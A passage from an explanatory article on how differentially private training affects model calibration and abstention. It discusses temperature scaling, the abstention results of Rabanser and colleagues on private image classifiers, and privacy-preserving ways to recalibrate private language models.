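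Recalibration carries over only partly to unfamiliar data. On HANS, a set of trick sentence pairs, the private MNLI classifier was right 52% of the time, about as often as guessing, and had a calibration error of 48 points. Temperature scaling fitted on MNLI reduced the error only to 35 points. Similarly, a language model recalibrated on ordinary trivia might still be overconfident about obscure chemists.

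### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Temperature scaling also can't separate a model's mistakes from its correct answers if the model is equally confident in both. It makes answers given with 75% confidence correct about 75% of the time, but when there are two possible answers, it never changes which predictions are more confident than others, so the error at any given coverage stays the same. With more options, the order can shift slightly.

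*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well private image classifiers make this separation. It compared six abstention methods on four datasets at ε = 7, 3 and 1. The best method overall uses versions of the model saved during training and declines to answer when the earlier versions often disagree with the final answer. The table gives the coverage at which a private classifier using this method matches the accuracy of a non-private one that answers everything.

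| Images | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Abstention can therefore restore accuracy, but on the hardest dataset the private classifier has to decline at least 74% of the images. The batches of 128 images were small for private training, so a better-tuned classifier might need to decline fewer.

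Rabanser and colleagues conclude that private training harms a classifier's ability to abstain by more than the drop in accuracy would imply. They measure the gap between a classifier's results and those of a perfect abstainer with the same overall accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-10, the gap for the best method grew from 0.009 without privacy to 0.152 at ε = 1.

However, this measure doesn't completely remove the effect of accuracy. If a classifier with accuracy a declines to answer at random, the gap is −a ln a, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. Less accurate classifiers have more room to score badly, so part of the increase may come from lower accuracy.

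Their small artificial example is more informative about rare facts. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. When trained without privacy, it classified the lone point correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1 it got the point wrong, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the privacy guarantee became stricter. A system that abstained when confidence was low would have answered incorrectly. The lone point corresponds to a singleton fact, although a two-class classifier cannot represent something it has never seen.

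### Overconfident and flattened at once

These overconfident classifiers are compatible with the results of Ramesh and Pruthi, whose private language models spread their probability over more tokens than the non-private one did. Flatter predictions can still be overconfident, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose a non-private model gives the town it ranks most likely a probability of 40% and is right 40% of the time. If a private model gives its most likely town 25% but is right only 10% of the time, its predictions are both flatter and more overconfident. Ramesh and Pruthi measured the spread, not whether the probabilities matched accuracy.

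The training also differed in how gradients were clipped. In a classifier, each gradient comes from one prediction, so clipping can shrink the correction from a confident mistake while leaving other examples alone. For the GPT-J models, clipping applied to whole sequences of 512 tokens, so the corrections from hundreds of predictions shrank together. This may weaken clipping's tendency to cause overconfidence. The non-private GPT-J also received far more updates, which alone could have made its predictions sharper. A direct test would be to ask a private and a non-private language model the same factual questions and compare each answer's probability with how often such answers are right.

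### Repairs that cost no privacy

Using public questions to recalibrate a private model or train it to abstain does not weaken its privacy guarantee. As with fine-tuning a private model to look facts up, the guarantee still holds because neither step uses the protected data again, a property called *post-processing*. Using saved versions of the model from during training, as Rabanser and colleagues did, does not weaken the guarantee either, because the DP-SGD guarantee covers every training step. Training five separate models and comparing their answers increases the total privacy loss, since all five use the private data. To keep the total at ε, each model must train at roughly ε/√5.

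A hospital may have no public data that resembles its records. Zhang and colleagues avoided the need for public data by setting aside a tenth of the private data and fitting the temperature on it with DP-SGD. Each record is used either to train the model or to fit the temperature, never both, so the overall ε doesn't increase. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version for several private databases that uses a noisy measure from each of how well different temperatures fit its data.

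Because of post-processing, the guarantee also covers the decision to abstain. Suppose that, without the department history in its training data, a model like VaultGemma would decline to name the chemist's birthplace 95% of the time and answer the other 5%. With the history included, at ε = 2, it can answer at most e² × 5%, or about 37%, of the time. A private model that reliably declines on facts it never saw must therefore usually decline on singletons too, which is the right behavior because it can't have learned them.

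Facts with dozens of mentions are harder, because the guarantee no longer determines whether the model knows them. A developer could ask VaultGemma public questions about such facts and train it to decline the ones it gets wrong. Jha and colleagues tried this with Granite, and it worked less well than they expected. They suspect that too many of the training answers, about 60%, were "I don't know". VaultGemma gets 89% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so a developer would have to deliberately limit the share of refusals among the training answers.

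Ramesh and Pruthi didn't try abstention training, but they expect that it could reduce the extra hallucination without eliminating it. The 2026 abstention studies described here used models with ordinary training, and the studies of private models used classifiers, so neither group shows how well a privately trained language model can recognize which facts it lacks.
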